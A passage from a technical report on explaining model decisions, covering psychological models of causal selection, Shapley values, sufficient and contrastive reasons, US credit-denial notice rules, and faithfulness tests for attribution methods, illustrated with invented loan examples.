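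Morris, Phillips and colleagues (2019), in *Quantitative causal selection patterns in token causation*, apply this to the box game, taking p as the probability of drawing the ball. Under the strict rule, the green ball was necessary, and it is sufficient whenever Joe also draws blue, so K = 1 − P(green) × (1 − P(blue)). This gives 0.94 for green and, with the colours swapped, 0.64 for blue. Under the lenient rule, neither ball was necessary and each is always sufficient, so K equals the ball's own probability, which is 0.10 for green and 0.40 for blue.

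The other model, Quillien's counterfactual effect size model, measures how much the outcome changes, on average, when the cause changes:

k = average of (ΔE/ΔC) × σ_C/σ_E

To compute k, one imagines many rounds, changes C in each, and records the change in E divided by the change in C. Multiplying by the ratio of their standard deviations σ removes the units. If C influences E, E does not influence C, and nothing else influences both, then k is the ordinary correlation between C and E across the imagined rounds.

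The answer depends on which rounds people imagine. Quillien and Lucas take their assumption from earlier research on counterfactual reasoning: people imagine rounds that are likely but also close to what happened. For each draw, with probability s they keep the actual result, and otherwise they draw again from the box. The number s is called the stability. For a ball that Joe did draw, the probability of drawing it in an imagined round is

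p = s + (1 − s) × P(ball)

The value that best fitted Quillien and Lucas's experiments was s = 0.73, which gives 0.757 for green and 0.838 for blue. If g and b stand for these two numbers, the correlation between drawing green and winning is

- **Strict rule:** k = √[b(1 − g)/(1 − gb)] = 0.75
- **Lenient rule:** k = √[g(1 − b)/(g + b − gb)] = 0.36

Swapping g and b gives the scores for blue, 0.58 and 0.46. Both models therefore score the rarer ball higher under the strict rule and the likelier ball higher under the lenient one. Under the strict rule, a ball decides the round only when Joe has also drawn the other. He draws blue more often than green, so green decides more rounds. Under the lenient rule, a ball decides the round only when the other is missing. Green is missing more often, so blue decides more rounds.

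### What people say about the box game

Morris and colleagues tested the game with ten probabilities for each ball, from 0.1 to 1, which makes 100 combinations. Each participant saw up to five combinations and rated, from 1 to 9, how much they agreed that Joe's green ball caused him to win. Under the strict rule, 999 people gave 4,964 ratings. On average, they rated green higher when it was rarer and when blue was more common, as both models predict. Under the lenient rule, 1,013 other people gave 5,039 ratings, and on average they rated green higher when it was more common. They also rated it slightly lower when blue was more common, which the effect size model predicts but the necessity-sufficiency model does not.

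The necessity-sufficiency model correlated with the average ratings at 0.73 under the strict rule and 0.64 under the lenient one. Quillien compared models on the same data, including a version of the effect size model that scales each ball's score against the other's. This version did better than all the rival models under the strict rule and about as well as the necessity-sufficiency model under the lenient rule. Without the scaling, the effect size model did worse under the lenient rule.

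These patterns describe averages, and people disagreed a good deal about the same round. Under the strict rule, about 70% of the average ratings were between 4 and 6, but only 20% of the individual ratings were. People were also much less inclined to pick out a cause that was certain to happen, much as they overlook the oxygen in a room. When every ball in the left box was green, the average rating of green, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.27, although the trend in the other conditions pointed to at least 0.41.

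### Games that tell the two models apart

Both models rank the same ball higher in the box game, so Quillien and Lucas designed games in which the models' rankings differ. In the first, a player draws from four urns and needs three coloured balls to win. The chance of drawing a coloured ball is 10% in two of the urns and 90% in the other two. The player draws four coloured balls, so no single ball is necessary for the win. The necessity-sufficiency model ranks the common balls higher, while the effect size model ranks the rare ones higher. The 37 participants rated the rare ones higher.

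In the second game, the player needs two coloured balls from three urns, with probabilities of 5%, 50% and 95%. When the player drew all three, 275 people gave the highest ratings to the 50% ball. This fits the effect size model, because the rare ball usually fails to appear and the common one usually appears, so the result usually depends on the 50% ball. Another 267 people saw a round with the same urns and rule, but in which the player missed the 95% ball, and they rated the 5% ball highest. Since only the actual result had changed, people must have been imagining alternatives close to that result.

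A third game, with 545 participants, required an orange ball and at least one purple ball, and two urns contained purple balls. The fourth used videos of a game like pinball, in which a flipper at the top sends a ball to one of two lower flippers. The 357 participants rated how far the top flipper caused a win. Their average rating was 7.11 when the lower flipper that the ball never reached pointed away from its bucket, and 4.95 when it pointed towards it. In the second case, the player would have won whichever way the top flipper had sent the ball. How far people think an object caused an outcome can therefore depend on another object that played no part in it.

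| Correlation with average ratings | Three urns | Orange and purple | Flippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect size model, s = 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Necessity-sufficiency model | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Effect size model, s = 0 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.08 |

Each correlation uses only five or eight averages, and Quillien and Lucas chose the stability to fit these same games, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The ranking in the last row is more informative. A model that ignores what actually happened does badly in every game. The other two models perform more similarly, though the necessity-sufficiency model clearly fits the averages better in the game with orange and purple balls.

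Both models still need an earlier step that decides which events were causes at all. In Quillien's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and breaks it. People wouldn't say that Billy's rock broke the bottle, but the effect size model assigns it some causal strength because it would have mattered in other cases.

Rehder, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Alternative Models of Counterfactual Reasoning*, tested a harder problem, in which causes form a chain and usually, but not always, produce their effects. They taught 47 students how four hormones in mice affect one another, then asked each student for 56 judgments, including how far one hormone was present or absent because of another. The effect size model, combined with the same assumption about imagined cases, correlated at about 0.95 with the average judgments about causes. For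 individual students, the average correlation was only 0.73, and the fitted stability varied widely between students. A model that predicts the average answer well may therefore still predict the wrong cause for a particular person.

### When people pick a group of causes

In all these experiments, people judged one cause at a time. In *Plural Causes*, Konuk, Quillien and Mascarenhas (2026) asked whether people also judge groups of causes, as when someone blames a fire's spread on "the dryness of the season and the strength of the wind". They propose that people treat such a group as a single event that happens only if all its members happen, and judge it as they would any other cause. The simpler alternative is that people judge each member separately and combine the results.

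The first experiment used the game with 5%, 50% and 95% urns and a player who drew all three coloured balls. The 356 participants rated the 5% and 95% balls about equally as single causes. When they rated pairs, Konuk and colleagues found that they clearly preferred the 50% and 95% balls, which is how a player usually wins this game. If they had judged pairs by combining their single-ball ratings, they would have rated the 50% ball equally highly with either partner. Over the three pairs, the effect size model's predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with the average ratings, while averaging the single-ball ratings gave −0.65.

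People also rated groups higher than single causes overall, perhaps because they liked the fuller description. Neither model explains this preference, and it had limits in a second experiment with 311 participants. To win, the player needed purple balls from urns A and B or yellow balls from urns C and D. In one round, the player drew the needed colors from A, B and D. In that round, 260 people gave the pair A and B the highest possible rating, and adding D lowered the rating. People seem to want all the causes that worked together and to object to one that did nothing.

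The most surprising results came from rounds that the player lost. When the player missed all four balls, the models' predictions correlated negatively with the ratings, at about −0.4. The correlations rose to 0.82 and 0.87 only after Konuk and colleagues assumed that people often treat a loss as requiring *every* ball to be missing, although under the actual rule missing one ball of each colour is enough to lose. They compare this to how "the boys didn't do their homework" usually means that none of them did. They present the explanation as tentative because they fitted it to the same data. If it is right, people may also pick out reasons for a credit refusal differently from reasons for an approval, since a refusal is likewise a failure to meet conditions.

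### Shapley values in the box game

The comparison below is this report's own calculation, not a published result. It treats the rule of the game as the model, the two draws as features, and a win as an output of 1. The baseline is an average round, so an absent draw takes its value at random from the box.

Under the strict rule, the chance of winning is 0.04 before either draw is known. Learning that Joe drew green raises it to 0.40 if blue is not yet known, and from 0.10 to 1 if blue is already known. Green's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.36 and 0.90, which is 0.63.

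| Method | Strict rule: green, blue | Lenient rule: green, blue |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size model, s = 0.73 | 0.75, 0.58 | 0.36, 0.46 |
| Necessity-sufficiency model, s = 0 | 0.94, 0.64 | 0.10, 0.40 |
| Shapley value, average round as baseline | 0.63, 0.33 | 0.27, 0.27 |
| Shapley value, neither ball as baseline | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 |

With an average round as the baseline, the Shapley value ranks green higher under the strict rule, as the models of human judgment do. Under the lenient rule it gives a tie, whereas people tend to prefer the likelier ball. When the baseline is neither ball, it gives a tie under both rules. That baseline contains no information about what is normal, so the Shapley value cannot reproduce a preference for abnormal causes.

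The agreement and the first tie do not depend on the particular probabilities. Green's Shapley value against an average round is

- **Strict rule:** ½ × (1 − P(green)) × (1 + P(blue))
- **Lenient rule:** ½ × (1 − P(green)) × (1 − P(blue))

Under the strict rule, the rarer ball always gets the larger score. The scores are always equal under the lenient rule, because swapping the colours changes nothing. As green becomes more common under the lenient rule, its Shapley value falls, but the people in Morris and colleagues' experiment gave it more credit.

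The two calculations imagine alternatives in the same way but score the balls differently. The Shapley value, as in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, averages a feature's effect over all probabilities p of the others being present. In this game, a present draw keeps its actual result and an absent one is drawn again from the box. The effect size model does the same, with the stability s in place of p. The Shapley value then multiplies how often a ball decides the round by how surprising the ball was. Under the lenient rule, blue decides 1.5 times as many rounds as green, but green is 1.5 times as surprising (0.9 against 0.6), so their Shapley values are equal. The effect size model replaces surprise with the spread of the imagined draws, which favours green less than surprise does, so blue scores higher.

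Two toy games can show that Shapley values do not always follow human causal selection, since one clear counterexample is enough. They can also show that the baseline affects the match, but not how often Shapley values and people would disagree about a real model. A loan model has many features, most of them graded and correlated, whereas the psychologists mostly tested independent events that either happen or don't. Participants also knew the rule of the game, but loan applicants rarely know the lender's rule.

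The human scores in the box game also come from a model, but for five rounds of Quillien and Lucas's urn games, we can compare Shapley values with what people actually said. The baseline is again an average round.

| What the player needed and drew | People's ratings (1 to 9) | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Three of four; drew all four | 10% balls 6.45; 90% balls 5.35 | 0.39; 0.04 |
| Two of three; drew all three | 5% ball 5.67; 50% ball 6.57; 95% ball 5.20 | 0.25; 0.23; 0.02 |
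| Two of three; missed the 95% ball | 5% ball 7.44; 50% ball 6.42 | 0.56; 0.33 |
| Orange and a purple; drew all three | Orange 7.44; 90% purple 6.17; 5% purple 4.11 | 0.048; 0.046; 0.046 |
| Orange and a purple; missed the 90% purple | 5% purple 7.57; orange 6.95 | 0.51; 0.04 |

The ball that people rated highest has the largest Shapley value in four of the five rounds, though the margin in the fourth row is tiny. In the second row, the rare ball narrowly has the largest Shapley value. The fourth row repeats the tie from the lenient rule because either purple ball would have been enough, but people rated the two about two points apart. People's ratings and Shapley values seem most likely to disagree when causes can replace each other, as a guarantor and a house could for one of the lenders. If most applicants own a house and few have a guarantor, people would probably rate the house higher,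 while the Shapley values would be equal.

The causes with the highest individual scores may not form the best explanation together. In Konuk and colleagues' game with purple and yellow balls, the probabilities of drawing each ball were 70% for A, 10% for B, 20% for C and 90% for D. When the player drew all four, the Shapley values are 0.05 for A, 0.31 for B, 0.38 for C and 0.02 for D. People also rated B and C as the most important single causes. Reporting the two largest scores would therefore give B and C, which are different colours and would not have won the game together. People gave mixed-colour pairs an average rating of 4.90, compared with 7.02 for the pairs that could win, A with B and C with D.

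## Cutting the scores down to a few reasons

Shortening an attribution carries a risk like the one in the game with purple and yellow balls, where the two highest-scoring balls could not have won together. Under completeness, the scores of all the features add up to the difference between output and baseline, but a selective explanation drops most of those features. The practitioner has to decide whether the remaining few should account for most of the difference, guarantee the output, or be enough to change the output if they are altered. These aims can lead to different lists for the same decision.

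The second invented lender, which requires 300 points for a loan, refused an applicant with 240. Compared with the average applicant, this person lost 60 points for debt, 40 for missed payments, 32 for income and 10 for years at the same address.

### Keeping the largest scores

The simplest method is to keep the k largest scores. With k = 2, the lender would name debt and missed payments, which account for 100 of the 142 points. Another method is to keep enough features to cover, say, 90% of the difference, which here takes three. But a percentage is hard to interpret when some features count in the applicant's favour. Compared with applicants the lender barely approved, this person lost 80 points for missed payments, but a higher income offset part of that loss, so the total difference was 70 points. Missed payments alone therefore account for 114% of the difference.

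Ranking scores by size regardless of sign can also present a feature that helped the applicant as a reason for refusal. In the comparison with barely approved applicants, income comes second at +16, ahead of debt at −6. An applicant who read "missed payments, income" would assume that their income was too low. To explain a refusal, the practitioner should rank only the features that counted against the applicant.

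Another way to get a short list is to penalise long ones while computing the scores. The lasso, which LIME and ContextCite use, does this by adding a penalty to the error of the fit:

λ Σᵢ |φᵢ|

A larger λ gives a shorter list. For example, a penalty that shrinks every score by 35 points would leave the applicant with −25 for debt, −5 for missed payments and nothing else. The number of reasons varies with the case, so an applicant with one overwhelming problem would get only one reason. The reduced scores no longer add up to the real difference. LIME avoids this by refitting with only the chosen features and no penalty.

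Both methods can go wrong when several columns record nearly the same thing. Suppose the lender splits the weight for debt between total debt and monthly repayments, which almost always rise and fall together, so that each gets a score of −30. The two largest scores are now −40 for missed payments and −32 for income, so debt is left off the list even though, at a combined −60, it is still the applicant's biggest problem. The 35-point reduction would also remove both debt columns and leave only missed payments.

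If the two columns always change together in the data used for the fit, the lasso treats −30 for each as equivalent to −60 for one and 0 for the other. Arbitrary details of the software may then determine which column the applicant hears about. The practitioner can avoid this by adding up the scores of related columns before ranking them, but someone has to decide which columns are related.

### Sets of features that guarantee the output

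Logicians who work on explanation look for the features that settle the outcome. Here the output is the decision to lend or refuse, and not the score. A set of features S is a sufficient reason if fixing those features at their values in x keeps the output the same, whatever the values of the others:

f(x_S, z_S̄) = f(x) for every possible input z

*Unifying Formal Explanations* (Bassan, Huang and Katz, 2026) distinguishes two senses in which a sufficient set of features can be as small as possible. The set is subset-minimal if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient, and cardinally minimal if no sufficient set has fewer features. If feature 1 guarantees the output alone, and features 2 and 3 guarantee it only together, both sets are subset-minimal but only the first is cardinally minimal.

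For the refused applicant, suppose that each of the four values can either stay as it is or change to the average applicant's. The applicant needs 60 more points. If only the debt has to stay as it is, the applicant could still be accepted, because an average income and payment record would add 72 points. Keeping both debt and missed payments as they are guarantees a refusal, because income and years at the address could add only 42. Keeping debt and income as they are is also sufficient, since the other two features could add only 50.

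When a formula just adds up points, a practitioner can find a smallest sufficient set by going down the ranked scores until the remaining features could no longer change the output, rather than fixing k in advance. This method can fail when features interact. In the ball game, the sufficient reasons for the win were the pairs of the same colour, which people also preferred as explanations. Sufficient reasons may therefore capture part of what people want when they name several causes together.

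The trees of Létoffé and colleagues are a more extreme case, because the deciding feature scores zero. In one tree with three features, the other two features have the largest scores, yet fixing both does not guarantee the output.

An exact guarantee can also require too many features to be useful. If the applicant's values could change to any realistic value, and not just to the average, an income of 55,000 would be enough for a loan. So would a debt of 30%, a clean payment record or 35 years at the same address. Only fixing all four features would then guarantee the refusal, and the explanation would be the full list again. Bassan and colleagues describe this rigidity as a common criticism of exact guarantees. The usual response is to require only that the output stays the same with a probability of at least δ:

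Pr(f(z) = f(x) | z_S = x_S) ≥ δ

Suppose again that each value either stays the same or changes to the average, and that each feature outside S has an even chance of changing. With the debt fixed, the applicant gets the loan only if both income and missed payments change, so the refusal stands 75% of the time. One reason is enough if δ is 0.75, but two are needed if δ is 1.

The best-known method of this kind is Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018. An anchor is a rule such as "if debt is at least 50% of income and there are at least two missed payments, the model refuses". The program estimates a rule's precision by generating altered inputs that satisfy its conditions and counting how often the model gives the same output. It builds rules one condition at a time. Among those that reach a target precision, such as 95%, it looks for the one with the greatest coverage,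 which is the share of inputs the rule applies to. This favours short rules, because each added condition excludes some inputs. Readers can also use coverage to see how widely the explanation applies, which they cannot learn from a list of scores. The precision estimate depends on how the program generates the altered inputs.

### Sets of features whose change would alter the output

The alternative is to look for a small set of features whose change could produce a different output. Bassan and colleagues call a set S a contrastive reason if

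f(z_S, x_S̄) ≠ f(x) for at least one possible input z

If the applicant's values can change only to the average, debt is one contrastive reason for the refusal, because an average debt would bring the score to exactly 300. The only other contrastive reason is income and missed payments together, because changing any other subset-minimal set of features would not reverse the refusal.

A sufficient reason must include at least one feature from every contrastive reason. Otherwise someone could change the output without changing any of the fixed features, so the fixed features would not guarantee it. The subset-minimal sufficient reasons are therefore the subset-minimal sets that overlap with every contrastive reason. In the example, such a set must contain debt, plus either income or missed payments, which gives the two pairs found above. The same relation holds in reverse, so a complete list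 of either kind is enough to work out the other. Mathematicians call this relation hitting-set duality, and Létoffé and colleagues trace its use here to Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faulty systems. The applicant's years at the address appear in neither list, so by this standard they are irrelevant to the refusal, although they lowered the score by 10 points.

Logicians often call a subset-minimal set of this kind a "contrastive explanation", a narrower idea than Lipton's. Suppose a neighbour with the same debt, income and years at the address got a loan because of a clean payment record. Debt is still a contrastive reason for the applicant's refusal, because lowering it would reverse the decision. But it cannot explain why the lender refused the applicant rather than the neighbour, who owes just as much. The logicians' definition involves only one real case, and any different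 output can usually serve as the foil.

In *Why this and not that?*, Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues (2025) propose a definition closer to Lipton's. An explanation of why two cases have different outcomes consists of three statements: one true of the first case, one true of the second, and one true of both. The shared statement must guarantee the first outcome when combined with the first statement, and the second outcome when combined with the second. The three statements must be as short as possible in total, and if several sets are equally short, the one with the longest shared statement is chosen.

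One of their examples can be adapted to loans. Suppose a lender accepts a guarantor, a house or savings as security, and offers a large loan to people with exactly two of these and a small loan to people with exactly one. One applicant has a guarantor and a house, and another has only a guarantor. The explanation for their different loans is that the first has a house and the second does not, given that both have a guarantor and neither has savings.

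Keeping the shared background separate also helps with the example of the match and the oxygen. People single out the striking as the reason the match lit, but neither a sufficient nor a contrastive reason does so. If the second case is an unlit match in the same room, the oxygen and the dryness go into the shared statement and the striking is the difference. Someone still has to choose a suitable second case.

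### How hard these sets are to find

A program can quickly find the smallest contrastive reason for a decision tree, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard. For neural networks, both problems are hard. A subset-minimal sufficient reason for a tree is easier to find, as long as the guarantee is exact. A program can start with all the features and try dropping each one in turn, keeping only those needed for the guarantee.

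This procedure can fail when the guarantee is a probability, because fixing an extra feature can lower a probability, although it never weakens an exact guarantee. Suppose a lender refuses 95% of applicants with two missed payments but only 85% of those who also have a high income. If δ is 0.9, missed payments are a sufficient reason on their own, but missed payments and income together are not. A program may therefore stop because it cannot drop any single feature, even though it could have dropped two at once.

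Earlier research showed that finding a subset-minimal sufficient reason of this probabilistic kind is NP-hard even for decision trees. Bassan and colleagues prove the same for neural networks and for models that combine many trees, even if the probabilities come from a fixed data set. Unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong, no fast program can guarantee finding a set within any fixed multiple of the smallest possible size.

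They get a much more favourable result for global explanations, which look for features that fix the output with probability at least δ *on average* over all inputs. Knowing one more feature may make a particular applicant's result harder to predict, but it never does so on average. Dropping features one at a time therefore works, and it is fast for any model that runs quickly, as long as the averages come from a fixed data set. A lender could use this method to find a short list of columns that mostly determine its decisions, but finding the reasons for one applicant's refusal is harder.

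NP-hardness matters less for small models. With ten columns there are only 1,024 possible sets of columns, and a program can check each one against a sample of past cases. Létoffé and colleagues describe this approach as a rigorous alternative to Anchors. But a sample can make a guarantee look stronger than it is. If only one applicant in the data earns exactly 40,250, that income appears to guarantee the refusal because the data include nobody else with that income. Grouping incomes into bands, as Anchors does, makes this less likely.

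### The reasons that US credit law requires

Lenders in the United States had to select reasons long before anyone used the methods above. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons or explain how to get them. Regulation B, which implements the act, requires the "principal reason(s)", and telling applicants only that their score was too low is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the regulation, also publishes an official commentary on it.

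According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, there is no required number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must be factors that the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out any principal reason, even one whose connection to creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant, such as the age of a car. If a factor such as a bankruptcy leads to automatic refusal, which makes it a sufficient reason in the logicians' sense, the lender must name it.

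For other refusals based on a scoring system, the commentary says the lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either for people at or just above the passing score or for all applicants. In a model that adds up points, these differences are the Shapley values against the chosen group, so the lender in effect reports the largest negative ones. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to either comparison's. It is unclear how to apply this test to a model with strong interactions, because its factors have no separate scores to compare with an average.

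A legally adequate reason can be less informative than an attribution in one respect, because the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", whereas an attribution would at least show the direction of the effect. Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applicants may also receive a list of up to four or five key factors that lowered their credit score. Those factors explain the score rather than the refusal, and the lender cannot substitute the list for its own reasons.

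The bureau amended Regulation B in April 2026, effective 21 July. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists three main changes, none of which concerns the notice of reasons. The commentary still contains the provisions described here.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew two circulars giving guidance on AI, along with dozens of other documents, through a notice in the Federal Register (2025) that called the withdrawal "not necessarily final". In the first, *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), the CFPB had told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if that left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons. It had also warned that after-the-fact explanation methods only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to check the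 approximation. The second, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), covered how to use the regulation's sample forms properly.

The bureau has marked the 2023 circular as archived and removed its text from the page. The 2022 circular was still online in full in July 2026, so a reader could mistake it for current guidance. The withdrawal did not change the act or the regulation, and under the commentary, lenders must still accurately describe the factors they used. The bureau withdrew only its explicit statement of how this duty applies to complex models.

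### Who benefits from the choice, and what to say about the rest

The lender chooses the comparison group, the number of reasons and how to group related columns. In the example, it could truthfully name either debt or missed payments as the main reason. By splitting the debt column, it could produce a two-reason list that omits debt. A lender could use this freedom to avoid naming a factor that would invite complaints. It would be less able to do so if it chose its method before seeing any results and used the same method for every applicant.

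A case in the ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) shows why the wording of a single reason matters. A bank had refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and a sufficient, steady income because it was not confident that the income would continue. The bank asked whether to cite "insufficient income" or "immigration status". The journal advised against both, since neither was the actual reason, and suggested wording such as "unable to determine continuation or stability of income". It added that citing immigration status might lead the applicant to suspect unlawful discrimination.

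The suggested wording is accurate, and it also protects the bank. But the bank doubted the income because of the applicant's immigration status. An applicant told only about the income might send more payslips, when proof of a longer right to stay could have been more useful. Both facts are part of the same chain of causes, and the rule about principal reasons does not specify how far back an explanation should go.

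The law's purposes also favour different reasons. The CFPB circular listed three purposes: to discourage discrimination, to help people improve their credit, and to let them correct mistakes. Discouraging discrimination requires the factors that really drove the decision, however awkward they are for the lender. Helping people improve their credit requires factors they can change, such as debt, and letting them correct mistakes requires factors that may rest on wrong data. Under Regulation B, lenders select reasons by importance, so a notice may name past missed payments, which the applicant can't undo, and leave out a smaller problem that the applicant could fix within a month.

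Naming a factor is also a limited safeguard against discrimination. One of the 2026 amendments removed liability for neutral criteria that merely have unequal effects. National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes a new comment under which such criteria are unlawful only if they act as proxies designed or applied with the intention of favouring or disadvantaging people. A notice can show that a lender used a particular factor, but not what the lender intended.

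Crosman (2026), in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks*, reports that from 1 January 2027 banks in Colorado must show customers *all* the data that AI used to deny them a loan, and give them a way to correct errors. An applicant cannot spot an error in data that the lender leaves out, so correcting errors requires the full record. A lender can still put the main reasons first and attach the data.

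A short list should also indicate what it omits. Giving a total for the remaining features preserves completeness and adds little length, but the practitioner should total the positive and negative contributions separately. In the comparison with barely approved applicants, for example, a single total of +10 would hide a 6-point loss for debt behind a 16-point gain for income. The reader also needs to know the comparison group and whether fixing a named problem would have been enough. The refused applicant could be told all of this in a few sentences: "Compared with our average applicant, you lost 60 points for debt and 40 for missed payments. Your income and your time at your address cost you another 42 points, and no factor raised your score above the average. With an average level of debt, you would have got the loan."

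## Testing whether an attribution is true to the model

Anyone with the lender's formula can check that debt lowered the applicant's score by 60 points. A neural network has no such formula. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that people who knew which features mattered to a model would not need an estimate. Researchers therefore test attributions indirectly, by altering the input, the model or the training data and checking whether the attribution scores fit the results.

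### Deleting and inserting features

The most common test removes features in order of their scores. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, set out two versions for photographs. The deletion test has three steps:

1. Rank the pixels by their scores.
2. Replace the highest-scoring pixels with a constant colour, a few at a time, and run the model on each altered photograph.
3. Plot the probability of the predicted class against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

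In the deletion test, which removes the highest-scoring pixels first, a small area under the probability curve is a pass because the probability fell sharply early on. The insertion test starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the highest-scoring pixels first, so a large area is a pass. A failure is harder to interpret, because the ranking may have missed what the model relied on, or the model may have reacted to the damage done to the photograph.

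The lender's chatbot gives a small example. Its answer, "25 dollars", came from a prompt with a fee schedule (A), a help page (B) and an irrelevant notice (C), and ContextCite ranked them in that order. The invented probabilities from that example give these deletion curves:

| Order of removal | Probability of "25" at the start and after each removal | Area |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.985, 0.900, 0.057, 0.047 | 0.49 |
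| B, A, C | 0.985, 0.961, 0.057, 0.047 | 0.51 |
| C, B, A | 0.985, 0.982, 0.953, 0.047 | 0.82 |

The test clearly shows that the ranking with the notice first is poor, but it hardly separates the other two rankings. Because it uses only the order of the scores, ContextCite's weights of 4.0, 3.0 and 0.2 would get the same result as weights of 100, 3 and 0.2, although the second set would badly misrepresent the fee schedule's influence.

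Before the deletion and insertion tests, researchers often judged an attribution map by whether it fell inside a box a person had drawn around the object. Petsiuk and colleagues objected that a model may recognise a car partly by the road beneath it. A map that correctly highlighted the road would then score lower. Deletion and insertion don't rely on human expectations, so researchers use them to measure faithfulness rather than plausibility.

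The main objection is that the altered photographs are unlike those the classifier was trained on. Petsiuk and colleagues acknowledge that if the first region restored to a blank canvas is oval, a classifier may call it a balloon. They start insertion from a blurred image to reduce the problem, but don't use blur for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred patch from its surroundings.

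The two tests can also favour different methods. RISE, the attribution method introduced in the same paper, hides random regions of a photograph and scores each pixel by the model's average output over the copies in which it is visible. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021), RISE had the best insertion score on 100 ImageNet photographs, 0.50 against 0.28 for both LRP and DeepLIFT. On deletion, where lower is better, LRP and DeepLIFT scored 0.014 and RISE 0.044. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) offers the explanation that deletion favours maps with sharp peaks, while insertion favours maps that spread the credit out. It prefers deletion because that test at least begins with the real photograph. Reporting only one of the two scores can make a method look better than it is.

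### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

For a short explanation, a full curve is unnecessary. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven text data sets on which people had marked the supporting passages, introduced two measures that apply to a chosen set of words. Let p(x) be the probability of the model's original answer and R the set of words in the explanation:

- **Comprehensiveness:** p(x) − p(x without R). A large value is a pass, because the model needed those words.
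- **Sufficiency:** p(x) − p(R alone). A value near zero is a pass, because those words were enough.

Suppose the chatbot's explanation cites only the fee schedule. Sufficiency is 0.985 − 0.953 = 0.03, a clear pass. Comprehensiveness is 0.985 − 0.900 = 0.09, which looks like a failure. An explanation that also cites the help page scores 0.93 on comprehensiveness. The fee schedule alone was a good reason for the answer, but the help page was a substitute for it, and comprehensiveness is lower for any explanation that omits a substitute. A selective explanation can thus fail this test even if everything in it is true. The two measures correspond roughly to necessity and sufficiency, which one of the models of human causal selection combines, and there is no reason to expect a short list to do well on both.

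*ERASER* describes measuring faithfulness as a topic that needs more research. One difficulty is that the test gives the model a few words from a review rather than a whole review. Later researchers softened the test by scaling each word's score to between 0 and 1 and using it as the probability of keeping that word. Dropping a word means setting its internal vector to zero. Dropping every word damages the model's prediction, and soft sufficiency is the share of that damage that the kept words prevent.

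Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a serious flaw in this procedure. A method that hands out high scores keeps more of the text, and a model that sees more of the text naturally gives an answer closer to its original one. These are some of their results for Llama-3.1-8B on film reviews:

| Method | Soft sufficiency (higher is better) | Words kept, on average |
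|---|---|---|
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 8 |
| Attention weights | 0.052 | 17 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 20 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.089 | 18 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 |

Random scores beat every established method in the table. Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, ranked first, but like the random scores, it had kept several times as many words as the established methods.

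Their correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share π of the words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 gives 0.81, 0.25 and 0.01, which lowers the expected number of words kept from 1.5 to 1.07. The researchers repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95. With this correction, random scores came last on sufficiency for both models when averaged over five data sets, as they should in a sound test. The comprehensiveness results were less reassuring, because random scores still beat three of the eight methods on one model and two on the other. Grad-ELLM did best on both.

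In the corrected test, most methods beat random scores only when the model kept more than half of the words. Huang and Chan cannot tell whether the models need a lot of context to do the task at all or whether the methods put the top words in the wrong order. Either way, the test gives little support to a three-word explanation of a long review. Huang and Chan also acknowledge that zeroed vectors remain unlike natural text, so the correction makes the comparison between methods fairer but does not solve the problem of off-distribution inputs.

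### Retraining the model after removal

Hooker and colleagues measured the size of that problem. A standard image classifier got 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs right, but only 0.5% after they replaced 90% of the pixels, chosen at random, with a constant value. A new classifier, trained from the start on photographs damaged in the same way, reached 63.53%. The remaining tenth of the pixels still contained most of the information, so the first classifier's accuracy fell much more because the pictures were unfamiliar than because evidence was missing.

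Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), uses this observation:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
2. In each image, replace the highest-scoring pixels, say the top 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training set. Hooker and colleagues trained five for each condition to average out chance.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test set, and repeat with other percentages.

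A method passes if accuracy falls faster than it does after random removal. In 2018 tests on three large image collections, the gradient, Integrated Gradients, ordinary SmoothGrad and Guided Backprop (a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals during the backward pass) all failed. Two variants of SmoothGrad, one that averages the squares of the noisy gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random removal.

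To check the deletion test, Hooker and colleagues made artificial data with 16 features, only four of which were informative, and ranked the features in exact reverse order of importance. Without retraining, accuracy dropped quickly, as it would with a good ranking, which suggests that even the worst possible ranking can do well on a plain deletion test. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features had been removed and the informative ones began to go.

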